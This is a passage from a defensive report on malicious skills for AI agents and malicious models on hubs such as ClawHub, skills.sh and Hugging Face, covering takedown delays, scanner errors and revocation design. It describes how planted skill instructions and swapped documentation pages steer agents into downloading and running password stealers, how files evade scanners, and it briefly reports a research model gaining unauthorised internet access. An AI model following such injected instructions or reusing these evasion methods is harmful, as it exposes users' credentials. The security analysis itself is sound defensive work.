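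Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely malicious. The 49 include some of the campaign's skills but also others, such as a shopping skill that collects full card details, so the count does not measure the campaign's size.

### What got past the new checks

According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub had four layers of checks by April: pattern matching on code, a search for signs of prompt injection, a review by a language model, and a VirusTotal scan. Tencent, whose staff help maintain ClawHub, wrote that these checks could effectively block attacks like February's, in which the malicious commands appeared openly in the text.

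In May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Like the February skills, the two fake stock-charting assistants it found relied on a required component that an outside page told the agent to install. Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts, but neither has published how long that took.

| Skill | What it did | Known time on ClawHub |
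|---|---|---|
| Two stock-charting assistants | Installed a program that steals data from Macs | Published on 17 May and gone by 25 June, so 39 days at most |
| omnicogg | Installed a similar program | Still up in mid-May, at least six weeks after its public disclosure in March |
| money-radar | Steered financial advice to links that earned its publisher money | No dates published |
| letssendit | Pooled agents' cryptocurrency to push up a token that its operator had bought cheaply | No dates published |

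The 39-day upper limit comes from the publication date of a news report on the findings, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The real lifetime may be much shorter.

omnicogg is the most troubling case, because the security company JFrog had already exposed it in March. It downloaded its malware from a server that researchers had publicly linked to the February campaign. VirusTotal still rated the skill clean, apparently because the publisher had padded one file to 22 megabytes, more than many scanners will read. ClawHub could have stopped this with a simple rule against listing anything its scanners cannot read in full. It is not known whether JFrog also reported the skill to ClawHub directly. If it did not, the six weeks show that nobody at ClawHub was matching its listings against published research, and if it did, they are six weeks of handling time.

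money-radar and letssendit contained no malware for an antivirus engine to find. money-radar fetched a list of about 60 financial products from its publisher's website each time somebody used it, and told the agent always to recommend the publisher's links. Someone reading the skill would have needed to ask who earned money from the advice.

Researchers have also bypassed the scanners in deliberate tests. Trail of Bits reported in June that its test skills had passed the checks on ClawHub and skills.sh, and that it had built three of the four in less than an hour. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless fake skill that passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. AIR, the security firm that made the skill, says it reached 26,000 agents.

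### How often the scanners are wrong

Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners on a 31 May 2026 snapshot of the latest versions of 67,453 skills. Most of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and 81.9% of those skills were flagged by only one.

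Much of the scanners' apparently near-total disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged 48.7% of all skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and the pattern matcher 6.6%, so neither could have matched most of SkillSpector's flags. SkillSpector did flag 79% of the skills that the pattern matcher flagged. The results from VirusTotal and the pattern matcher are stronger evidence of disagreement, because the two flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, and about 340 would have overlapped by chance.

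The scanners also divide by the kind of danger, as the share of skills each one flagged shows.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern matcher | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

These are not true error rates, because ClawScan's verdict is automatic and takes the scanners' findings into account. If ClawHub relied on the scanners without ClawScan, blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove more than half the marketplace and still leave 50 of the 206 malicious skills. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would catch at most 14 of the 206, since SkillSpector flagged no more than that.

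As a compromise, ClawHub leaves suspicious skills up with a warning. But ClawScan rated 37.8% of all skills suspicious, so the warning is too common to be very informative, and an unattended agent that installs skills by command may never see it.

Reading the instructions of all 25,504 suspicious skills once would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. This estimate excludes the skills' scripts and assumes about four minutes per skill, because the median instructions are 5,562 characters long, or roughly 900 words.

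Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for Snyk, report much better results. Their detectors for the most serious problems caught 90–100% of the 76 confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Both figures overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers found the 76 by checking skills that their own scans had flagged, so the sample excludes any malicious skill that every detector missed. The false-alarm test used popular, well-kept skills, which are easy to clear. Even for skills like these, zero false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

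The same detectors flagged 534 of the 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or 13.4%. The 76 confirmed cases mean that at least 14% of these flags were correct, since nobody had reviewed the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold every flagged skill until a person has reviewed it. In February, this would have required reviewing a few hundred skills and would probably have stopped most of the campaign.

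*Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026) offers the best evidence on missed threats. It covers 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, excluding the most popular skills and those nobody uses. A language model read every file in each listing and flagged 338 listings (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. Reviewers then read 140 randomly chosen unflagged listings in full and found no missed threats.

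With no misses in 140 unflagged listings, the true miss rate is probably below 2.1%. That is reassuring for someone installing one unflagged skill but less so for a marketplace, because 2.1% of the 5,971 unflagged listings would be about 125 malicious skills, more than a third as many as the scanner flagged.

The false alarm rate is unknown because human review of the flagged listings was unfinished. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat contained openly labeled hacking tools, which some marketplaces may want to allow. In 89 repeat scans, the scanner gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Most of the changed verdicts were on borderline listings, so an attacker might get a borderline skill through by uploading it again. Metano Labs, which built the scanner, also carried out much of the study, and no outsider has checked the results.

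Koc and colleagues suggest that the most accurate test is to run a skill in a sealed environment and watch what it does. The October profile ran all but three of its listings this way and found 44 threats, compared with 303 from reading the files. Only 11 threats turned up in both. But each listing was run only once, so a skill that misbehaves only on a certain date or with a certain kind of file would have looked harmless. Running skills also takes more resources than reading them, and a few runs are unlikely to catch an attacker who expects them.

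Attackers are also learning to hide instructions from whoever reviews a skill. VirusTotal, which had analysed 35,878 skills by October 2026, covers the practice in a separate post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

### Reports, deadlines and appeals

Scanners will miss some malicious skills, so a marketplace also needs a way for people to report them. Any signed-in ClawHub user can report a skill. OpenClaw's February announcement also gave an e-mail address for reports of suspicious behaviour and for publishers who thought a scan had wrongly flagged their skill. It set no deadline for answering either, but OpenClaw promised a formal reporting process with defined response times in the days that followed.

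Microsoft's one-business-day promise for Visual Studio Code extensions is firmer, and PyPI's published handling times let outsiders check its performance without any promise.

A malicious listing on skills.sh or the MCP Registry may need to be reported in two places, because another host stores the files and removing the listing doesn't delete them. An ordinary user who finds a strange program on a laptop probably would not know whom to contact, though a takedown firm would.

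ClawHub has removed skills when researchers sent it specific names, as Unit 42 did, but seems to have been slower to act on names that were published without being sent to it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues noticed that others had already reported some of the malicious skills still available on 5 February, and concluded that the field lacked a workable way to pass on such findings.

Researchers sometimes hold findings back from the marketplaces. When Pandey and colleagues at Metano Labs finished *Beyond Maliciousness*, they had not reported any of their 338 flagged listings to ClawHub or skillsmp. Their policy is to wait until a person has confirmed each verdict. This protects publishers from false accusations, which matters when nobody knows how many of the flags are wrong. But any truly malicious listings among them stay up in the meantime, unless somebody else notices.

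## Copies and installed tools that a removal does not reach

After the invented skill Invoice Sorter was removed from its marketplace, one copy remained in a second catalogue and another on the bookkeeper's machine, and the stolen passwords still worked. Real takedowns can leave the same things behind. A campaign on skills.sh in July 2026 ended with a fast removal, but the malicious skills had already been up for three weeks.

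### The skills.sh campaign of July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. Its owner imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers getpaperclipp.com and copies Paperclip's whole source code into a look-alike GitHub organisation |
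| 5 July | The copied skills, still clean, appear on skills.sh |
| 6 July | The attacker hides a downloader in the copied source code but leaves the skills alone |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, and reporters catch it in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker publishes a second package there, and a reporter catches it within the hour |
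| 30 July | The attacker makes the downloader run whenever somebody installs the copied Paperclip |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills late in the day |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's notice |

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and gave a command that downloaded a program from getpaperclipp.com, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program searched 127 places for login keys, cloud and registry credentials, and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker.

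PyPI's reporters were far quicker than anyone watching skills.sh, but the packages may have stayed available for a time after the early reports. Both packages had recorded downloads until 26 July, 13 days after the first package appeared. Some of those downloads may have come from mirrors and scanners.

### Whether response time mattered

Li and colleagues conclude from this campaign that response time is not the binding constraint. The twelve-hour response was quick for a marketplace, and copies survived anyway. They are right about handling time, because the malicious skills were up for about 22 days (528 hours), and an instant response to Zenity's notice would have shortened that by at most about 2%.

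Detection delay made up the other 98% of the takedown latency. If somebody had reported the skills within two hours, as happened on PyPI, nearly all of the installs after 11 July would have received no malicious file, and there would have been far fewer copies to track down.

The evidence on copies is also weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that copies remained in downstream repositories and catalogues, but their source, Zenity, writes only that copied instructions may remain there. Copies on users' machines are more likely to have remained, because nothing in the skills framework deletes them. TechRadar reports that people who installed the skills have to remove them by hand.

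The leftover copies still depended on the attacker's domain, because the setup guide contained no malware of its own and fetched the program from there each time. Suspending that domain would make the command fail in every copy, including those nobody had found. The attacker changed the download address on 30 July but kept it under getpaperclipp.com, so one suspension would have covered both addresses. Zenity advises defenders to block the domain themselves.

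Neither step disables stolen credentials. Zenity advises replacing every credential the machine could reach unless the user can rule out that the program ran. A takedown can't replace them, because they belong to dozens of services.

### What an install count shows

The campaign's best-known number, 1.7 million installs, is the sum of the counters on all the Paperclip skills. Vercel counts installs rather than people, so a build server that is set up from scratch for every job can add many. The counters also started on 5 July, while the skills were still clean.

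The skills' install counters were almost equal, which suggests a lot of double counting. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, almost six times as many. Later in the month, individual skills repeatedly showed close to 300,000, about a sixth of the final total. The simplest explanation is that one command usually installed the whole family and raised every counter by one. In that case the number of installs was closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. A bot that inflated all the counters together would produce the same pattern, and then the true number could be much lower.

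Even fewer installs would have led to a theft, because an agent that never had to set up Paperclip had no reason to open the guide. But the counters leave out anyone who copied the files directly from GitHub. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were.

Inflated counts are common elsewhere. Koi describes a campaign of malicious editor extensions with 2.7 million downloads on the Visual Studio Code marketplace, many of them faked, though thousands of developers installed the extensions. A high count is poor evidence of how many victims there are, but it helps an attacker find more. The Paperclip skills ranked eighth on skills.sh's trending list on the day they turned malicious and were still trending three weeks later.

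### Copies in other catalogues and repositories

In early February 2026, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, quickly removed a batch of ClawHub skills that imitated popular ones and banned the accounts behind them. Pluto Security's *Clawing Out* then found that one of the skills, bird-js, was still available on SkillsMP, a catalogue of over 145,000 skills gathered from public code repositories. SkillsMP's listing came from ClawHub's public GitHub repository, which had kept copies of delisted skills.

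The copy looked more trustworthy than the original because SkillsMP listed OpenClaw as the author and showed the GitHub stars for OpenClaw's repository. It still contained the malicious instructions. People could also still get removed skills as a ZIP file or through tools that clone whole repositories. Pluto describes only one skill in detail, shortly after its removal, so its finding shows that people could still get the skill, but not how many did or for how long.

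Another catalogue that had copied five skills from the campaign did better by blocking the downloads and replacing each listing with a warning page. Someone who had already installed one of the five could look it up and learn that it was malicious, which an ordinary "not found" page would not have shown.

Copies spread on GitHub without any catalogue, because anyone can fork a repository, which means copying it to their own account, and the fork survives when the original disappears. The security firm AIR reported on 26 November 2026 that an attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July, each with a hidden Windows password stealer. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the attacker's account was gone by then but that AIR still counted 487 affected repositories, 413 of them forks.

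Another 20 were one developer's genuine projects. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to them, along with a job that sent the projects' secrets to a chat channel. Deleting the attacker's account did not affect those 20, because the attacker had used the developer's account to change them.

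skills.sh also still listed one of the fake skills on 29 November, with an install command and three passes from its scanners. The listing pointed to the deleted account, so the command may have had nothing left to fetch. In this case the source disappeared first and the listing stayed, the reverse of what happened on ClawHub.

Finding the copies is hard for anyone outside GitHub. In *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*, a developer writing as mrveiss (2026) describes reporting a fake skill repository on 17 August. GitHub removed it six days later. On 29 August, mrveiss compared every repository of the same name with the genuine project and found a fake by a second attacker. It had been online since 30 July and was still up in mid-September.

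Both of the second attacker's repositories held an identical archive, but GitHub offers no search by a file's hash, or fingerprint. Its text search does not look inside archives and had not indexed an account so new and small. GitHub itself could easily find such a match, because Git, the software it runs on, already identifies every file by a hash.

### A clean listing with a changing page behind it

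A skill can also pass a marketplace's checks and stay listed while the danger comes from somewhere else. In June 2026, AIR set out to demonstrate this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR proposed the skill to a repository with 156 skills and around 36,000 stars (The Hacker News, 2026). The maintainers accepted it within days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

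The skill told the agent to install Google's Stitch software by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai, an address that AIR, not Google, owned. At first the link led to the genuine documentation, so scanners found nothing wrong. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's e-mail address to AIR and did nothing else.

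*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found that each instruction in the file would also suit an honest skill, and that only the address was wrong. The file told the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever was missing, and not bother the user with technicalities. It was still in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its account of the test.

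Hoppe could check the file and how it got into the repository. AIR counted 26,000 agents from the e-mail addresses its script sent back. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed that figure, or AIR's claims that corporate accounts were among them and that it could have taken full control of the agents. AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. Li and colleagues repeat the number without saying that it is unconfirmed. The method is better supported, since Trail of Bits had independently bypassed the same kind of scanner three weeks earlier.

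Li and colleagues report that AIR's researchers also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or one in eight, rely on outside instructions that could change. Most of these skills are presumably honest, but their authors may not control the pages they link to. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes such a case, in which authors had written made-up web addresses into their examples and some of those addresses led to scams.

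Outside software creates the same gap. In a January 2026 demonstration by SafeDep, a skill's script depended on an unpinned package. The script could pass review because no malicious version of the package existed yet, but an attacker could publish one later.

A marketplace that scans the skill again will find only what the first scan found. Someone has to recheck the linked page as an agent would see it, and the takedown notice has to go to the page's host or registrar. Taking down the page disarms every copy of the skill.

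### How other systems recall what people have installed

Browsers, phones and code editors all have ways to reach software after it is installed, and the web has a similar mechanism for certificates, the files that prove a site's identity to a browser.

| What is recalled | How the signal travels | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extensions | The browser maker publishes a blocklist, and each browser downloads it and disables any matches | Usually within about a day of listing | The browser is offline, or the attacker returns under a new extension ID |
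| Mobile apps | The store's operator tells phones to delete or disable the app | No public deadline | The phone doesn't use the operator's services, or the app has already changed the system |
| Visual Studio Code extensions | The editor fetches a block list and uninstalls any matches | Within minutes of listing, if the editor is running | Editors that use another marketplace may not get the signal |
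| Web certificates | The issuer publishes the revocation, and browsers look it up or receive a condensed list | 24 hours for a stolen key, up to five days for lesser faults | Many browsers carry on if the lookup fails |
| Code-signing certificates | The issuer publishes the revocation, and the operating system checks it | Slower when the publisher has other, legitimate programs | Older signatures can stay valid, and malware can borrow a genuine signed program |

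Google decides separately whether to remove an extension from the Chrome store and whether to disable it on users' machines. Chrome disables an extension wherever it is installed if Google classes it as malware, but only notifies the user if Google removed it for breaking another rule. Delisting a skill is closest to the second case, except that the skill's user gets no message.

Remotely deleting a malicious app does not always undo the changes it has made to a phone. In March 2011, Google pulled a wave of malicious Android apps from its store and within days deleted them remotely from people's phones. Some of the apps had already used a security hole to take deeper control of the phones, so Google also had to send out a repair program.

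According to Microsoft's published source code, Visual Studio Code has checked the block list for extensions every five minutes, so the time Microsoft takes to confirm a report matters far more than the time a block takes to reach installed editors. But several popular editors built on the same code use a different marketplace, Open VSX, and the campaign that Koi describes had more than 200,000 downloads there too.

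Web certificates have the firmest deadlines. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, requires issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if somebody has stolen its key. In July 2024 the issuer DigiCert found that it had not properly checked who controlled the domains behind about 83,000 certificates, and gave its customers a day to replace them. Because revocation would have shut down working services, one customer obtained a court order against it, and DigiCert let some others wait until 3 August.

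A certificate's revocation also has to reach the browser. Browsers traditionally accepted a certificate if the revocation lookup got no answer, so an attacker who controlled the victim's connection only had to block the lookup. The industry is now shortening certificates' lifetimes instead, so that a bad certificate expires soon even if its revocation never reaches a browser. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029.

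Code-signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a program, are harder to withdraw because one certificate may cover many honest programs. Under the Forum's rules in 2022, a publisher had 72 hours to answer a report of signed malware, and the issuer could then agree on a revocation date with the publisher. When Apple withdrew a certificate from Facebook in January 2019 because of one data-collecting app, Facebook's staff lost all the internal apps that depended on that certificate. AIR's November case involved no bad certificate to withdraw, because the attacker's kit started a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which then loaded a malicious file from the same folder.

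### What a revocation check for skills would need

Li and colleagues call for a revocation channel in the skill specification but do not design one. The systems above suggest four parts.

A skill would first need a stable identity, such as its publisher's account and its name, that stays with it when another catalogue copies it. SkillsMP's page for bird-js, which credited the skill to OpenClaw, shows why. An attacker who copies a skill will drop or change its identity, so this measure works best for honest mirrors and for listings whose publisher has turned malicious.

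The second part, a hash, handles changed names. Hashing each file would be better than hashing the whole folder. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign put the same setup guide in seven places, so one file hash on a revocation list would have matched all seven, while folder hashes would have needed an entry for every skill. A hash misses any file the attacker has altered, and it does not cover linked pages. Li and colleagues point out that the hash of AIR's test skill would have stayed the same throughout the attack. The revocation list would therefore have to include web addresses too, and the runtime would have to check them before the agent opens a page or runs a command that does so.

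Li and colleagues also propose binding a user's approval to the hash, so that changed files need new approval. To avoid constant prompts, they suggest asking again only if the change in behaviour exceeds a set threshold. That threshold would be hard to set, since changing one web address is enough to turn a harmless skill into an attack.

The third part is a regular check of installed skills against the revocation list. If a runtime downloads the list every six hours, a recall takes up to six hours longer to arrive, and three on average. Checking skills whenever the agent loads them would keep a revoked skill from starting, and takes little computation because the list is already on the machine. OpenClaw's tool records what it installs, but a skill that somebody unpacked from a ZIP file may not be in any record, so the runtime would have to examine the skill folders themselves.

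The runtime also needs a rule for when it cannot check the list. If it always carries on, malware can escape the check by blocking the connection. If it always stops, a fault at the list's operator stops everybody's agents. In November 2020, a slow Apple server that checked developers' certificates made programs on Macs around the world hang when people opened them. As a compromise, the runtime could rely on the last downloaded list for, say, a day and then suspend only the skills that can run code or reach credentials.

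The check also has to run where a skill can't tamper with it. The password stealer in AIR's November report first set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the folders it used, and a skill with the user's full permissions could tamper with a revocation list in a similar way. If the runtime finds that a revoked skill has already run, it should tell the user. If it only deleted the files, the user wouldn't know to change their passwords.

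Marketplaces could keep many installed copies from working long after a removal by giving approvals an expiry date, as short-lived certificates have. An approval might last a week unless the marketplace renewed it, so an installed copy would stop working within a week of its listing's removal. ClawHub already re-scans its active skills every day, so renewals would need little extra scanning. However, skills would also stop working on machines that stayed offline for long, and on all machines if the marketplace shut down. Expiry also wouldn't stop a copy from running in an agent that ignores the date.

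## What model providers and model hubs can switch off

Malware on a user's machine can interfere with a revocation check that runs there. A model provider can run the check on its own servers, because an agent built on a hosted model needs a response from the provider before each step. The provider can refuse to respond, and nothing on the user's machine can override that. Providers also run tool directories, decide who may have an account, and choose which model versions to serve. A model hub has much less control, because its users download the files and run them elsewhere.

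### Provider-run directories

Anthropic runs one catalogue of connectors (MCP servers that its assistant Claude can use) for all Claude products, from the phone app to Claude Code. Claude can also suggest any connector in the catalogue during a chat. Removing a malicious connector should therefore end both its listing and Claude's suggestions of it in every product at once.

The directory terms let Anthropic remove any listing at any time, for any reason, including user complaints and security concerns. Anthropic promises initial and ongoing reviews in its directory policy, but the terms state that it has no duty to monitor listings. Neither document sets a deadline for removal. Anthropic asks developers to respond to security issues "promptly", which is too vague for an outsider to show that a response was late.

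The policy's content rules are more useful. Anthropic bans skills that tell Claude to load instructions from outside sources. This rule would have excluded AIR's test skill, which sent agents to a documentation page that AIR later replaced. A reviewer could have applied the rule while the page was still harmless. The bans on sponsored content and on moving cryptocurrency would have excluded money-radar and letssendit, two of the skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub.

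The terms cover the removal of a listing but not what happens to people who already use the tool. When a user disconnects a connector, Anthropic deletes the access tokens it holds for that connector. Anthropic could presumably do the same for every user of a malicious connector. A program on a user's machine would remain, and the connector's operator would keep any data it had already received.

### Accounts

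A provider can also cut off customers who use its models to do harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company guards its models from training to public release. A Japanese news article on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that after release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a check on a single request cannot do. The article gives no times for detecting such users or closing their accounts.

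Closing an account can also stop an attacker's own agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model, discovered by the security company JFrog, that was really a program for stealing credentials. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uploaded it on 24 November 2026. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the machine that had built it and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. If the agent reached GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI could have stopped it by closing one account. But the operator could then have opened another account or switched to a different model, much as banned publishers return to marketplaces under new names.

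### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output in the company's own research systems. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher's program has no stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the servers briefly store each permission to run instead of checking again at every step, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. That rule is safe for research, where only OpenAI's staff have to wait, but in a public service it would stop every customer's agents whenever the system failed.

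The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they exclude detection and the decision to act. An incident on 20 September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access, shows how long those steps can take. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work until 2.5 hours after that. The article does not explain the gap. If staff spent those hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved almost no time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system now pauses a job automatically when a model reaches the internet, which removes the wait for a decision in that situation.

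OpenAI can also hold back a model before release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Any provider could withdraw a released version, since the model runs on the provider's own machines. But withdrawing it would interrupt every honest customer who uses it, so withdrawal makes sense for a fault in the model and not for one bad skill.

### Refusing a bad page or skill for every user

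A provider could respond to a bad skill more precisely by keeping a list of known bad web addresses and skills, similar to a browser's blocklist. When the model tried to open a page with the provider's own browsing tool, the provider's servers would check the address against the list and refuse to return the page if the address was on it.

Skills need a different check, because they usually sit on the user's machine. But the model has to read a skill's instructions before it can follow them, so the provider receives the text wherever the agent got the skill. The provider could recognise a known bad skill from a second catalogue, a GitHub fork or a ZIP file, even if the user installed it months ago.

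The provider could also check the commands its model writes. To follow the setup guide in the Paperclip campaign, a model had to write the attacker's address into its output. A provider with that domain on its list could have stopped the download, even though no browser was involved.

If the provider's servers refreshed their copy of such a list every minute, a new entry would protect all the provider's users within a minute, without each machine having to download a revocation list. OpenAI's 35-second delay, which also comes from stored permissions, suggests that a minute is realistic.

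EconoTimes reports that OpenAI monitors its models across most internal and external uses. For a company that already does this much, the extra monitoring would be modest. Comparing text with a list is also simpler than judging whether an unfamiliar request is dangerous.

The list would still miss any address that appears only in a skill's script, because the model does not read the code and so the provider never sees the address. It would protect agents on another company's model only if the companies shared their lists, and it would not protect agents on a model that runs on the user's own machine.

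Most important, the list can include only what somebody has already reported. Suppose a provider's models run 30% of all agents, and its list includes 60% of malicious items by the time an agent encounters them. The list would then stop 18% of all agents' encounters with malicious items. In Lee and colleagues' data, Google Safe Browsing listed about 3 in 100 phishing addresses while their pages were up. If the provider's list were that incomplete, it would stop about 1% of encounters.

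A mistaken warning would reach agents as fast as a correct one. If a provider wrongly blocked a popular documentation site, no agent on its models could read it, so site owners would need a quick way to appeal.

### How model hubs scan files

Hugging Face checks uploads with several scanners, but attackers have found ways past them. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* mentions the antivirus scanner ClamAV. Another scanner, Picklescan, looks for malicious code in pickles, a Python file format that developers often use to store models. Loading a pickle runs the instructions in it, so a malicious one can take over a machine before the user has asked the model anything.

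In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Picklescan had missed. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that the attacker had compressed them in an unusual format. Picklescan also handled broken files poorly, because it checked that a pickle was valid before looking for malicious code. Python runs a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so code at the start of a broken file runs before Python reaches the fault. CNCF's *nullifAI* records that Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and that Picklescan's developers then improved the tool. The Next Web (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since brought in the security companies JFrog and Wiz to strengthen its scanning.

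Scanning can also come too late. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that contained only a 10-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker control of the user's machine. After three days and 108 downloads, some scanners had found nothing wrong and the others still had the file in their queue. A size check would have raised suspicion, because the weights of a Qwen2 model, the numbers it learned in training, take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

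A newer method hides the attack in the chat template, a small script that the program running the model applies to each prompt. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a project called malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. About 226,000 held models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models at home, and five of these, or about one in 45,000, were malicious. Koi found a far higher share, 12%, on ClawHub in February, but malspark could count only the attacks it was built to recognise.

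An account called Mir2k had published two of the five models, with a Windows program hidden behind the model's weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacker changed the template on 26 November so the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three models gave coding agents a command to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". When an agent runs on a model like these, the model itself issues the attacker's commands, and there is no provider to refuse them.

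### How long malicious files stay on a hub

| Case on Hugging Face | Time up | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Two pickle models, January 2025 | Not known | Within 24 hours of the report |
| Android malware, early 2026 | About 29 days when researchers investigated | Quickly after the report |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | 3 days when found | After the report, time not given |
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Not known exactly | By the day after discovery |
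| Two Mir2k models, November 2026 | 3 to 6 days | By the day after malspark published |
| 13 repositories in JFrog's case, November 2026 | Less than a day | Same day |

Where the removal time is known, Hugging Face acted within about a day of a complaint, but hours to a month passed before anyone complained. Detection also takes most of the time for phishing sites and skills. All six cases come from researchers who published what they found, so they leave out malware that Hugging Face caught by itself and malware that nobody has found.

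Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* reports that the attackers in the Android case generated a new version about every 15 minutes, so a fingerprint went out of date almost as soon as it was made. When one repository went offline, the attackers moved to another link with new icons and the same code.

The fake OpenAI model copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter and told users to run a file that stole their passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Most of the downloads were probably fake. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the model, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns.

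HiddenLayer also found six repositories from 24 April, 13 days earlier, whose loaders fetched commands from the same page on a public text-sharing site. After a report on any of the seven, Hugging Face could have found the others by searching for the page's address. Taking down the page would have stopped all seven loaders from fetching commands.

### Hugging Face as a file store

Attackers also use Hugging Face to store ordinary malware for attacks that begin elsewhere. In the ClawHub campaign of early 2026, according to the security company Acronis, the skills aimed at Macs downloaded a password stealer from a bare IP address, and others sent users to password-protected archives. These details don't support Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, which relies on Acronis's analysis but presents the malware storage on Hugging Face as part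 of the ClawHub campaign.

The files on Hugging Face belonged to two other operations, one of which targeted Vietnamese financial organisations in January. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* also describes the two platforms' cases separately. Removing the files would therefore not have affected the ClawHub skills, but it would have helped against the two other operations, because their first programs had to fetch the next stage from Hugging Face.

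### Downloaded weights

A hub cannot recall a model that somebody has already downloaded. Hugging Face had disabled all five of malspark's models by 28 November, but people had downloaded them 2,428 times, and Faisal reports that one copy was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models. People who downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November have the hidden program without the template that starts it, so updating the template from a surviving copy would make it dangerous.

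The same limit applies to models that do what their publishers promise but are useful to attackers. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels indicating that their safety filters had been removed. Hugging Face took down one that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. A person whose account OpenAI has closed can download one and run it at home, where no provider can cut it off.

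## What response times autonomous agents would need

Blocklists, quarantines and account bans take effect only after somebody notices the malicious item. The harm it does in the meantime depends on how many agents fetch it and how many of those run it. Researchers have measured parts of this behaviour but have not compared it with people's.

### What agents do with bad links, files and packages

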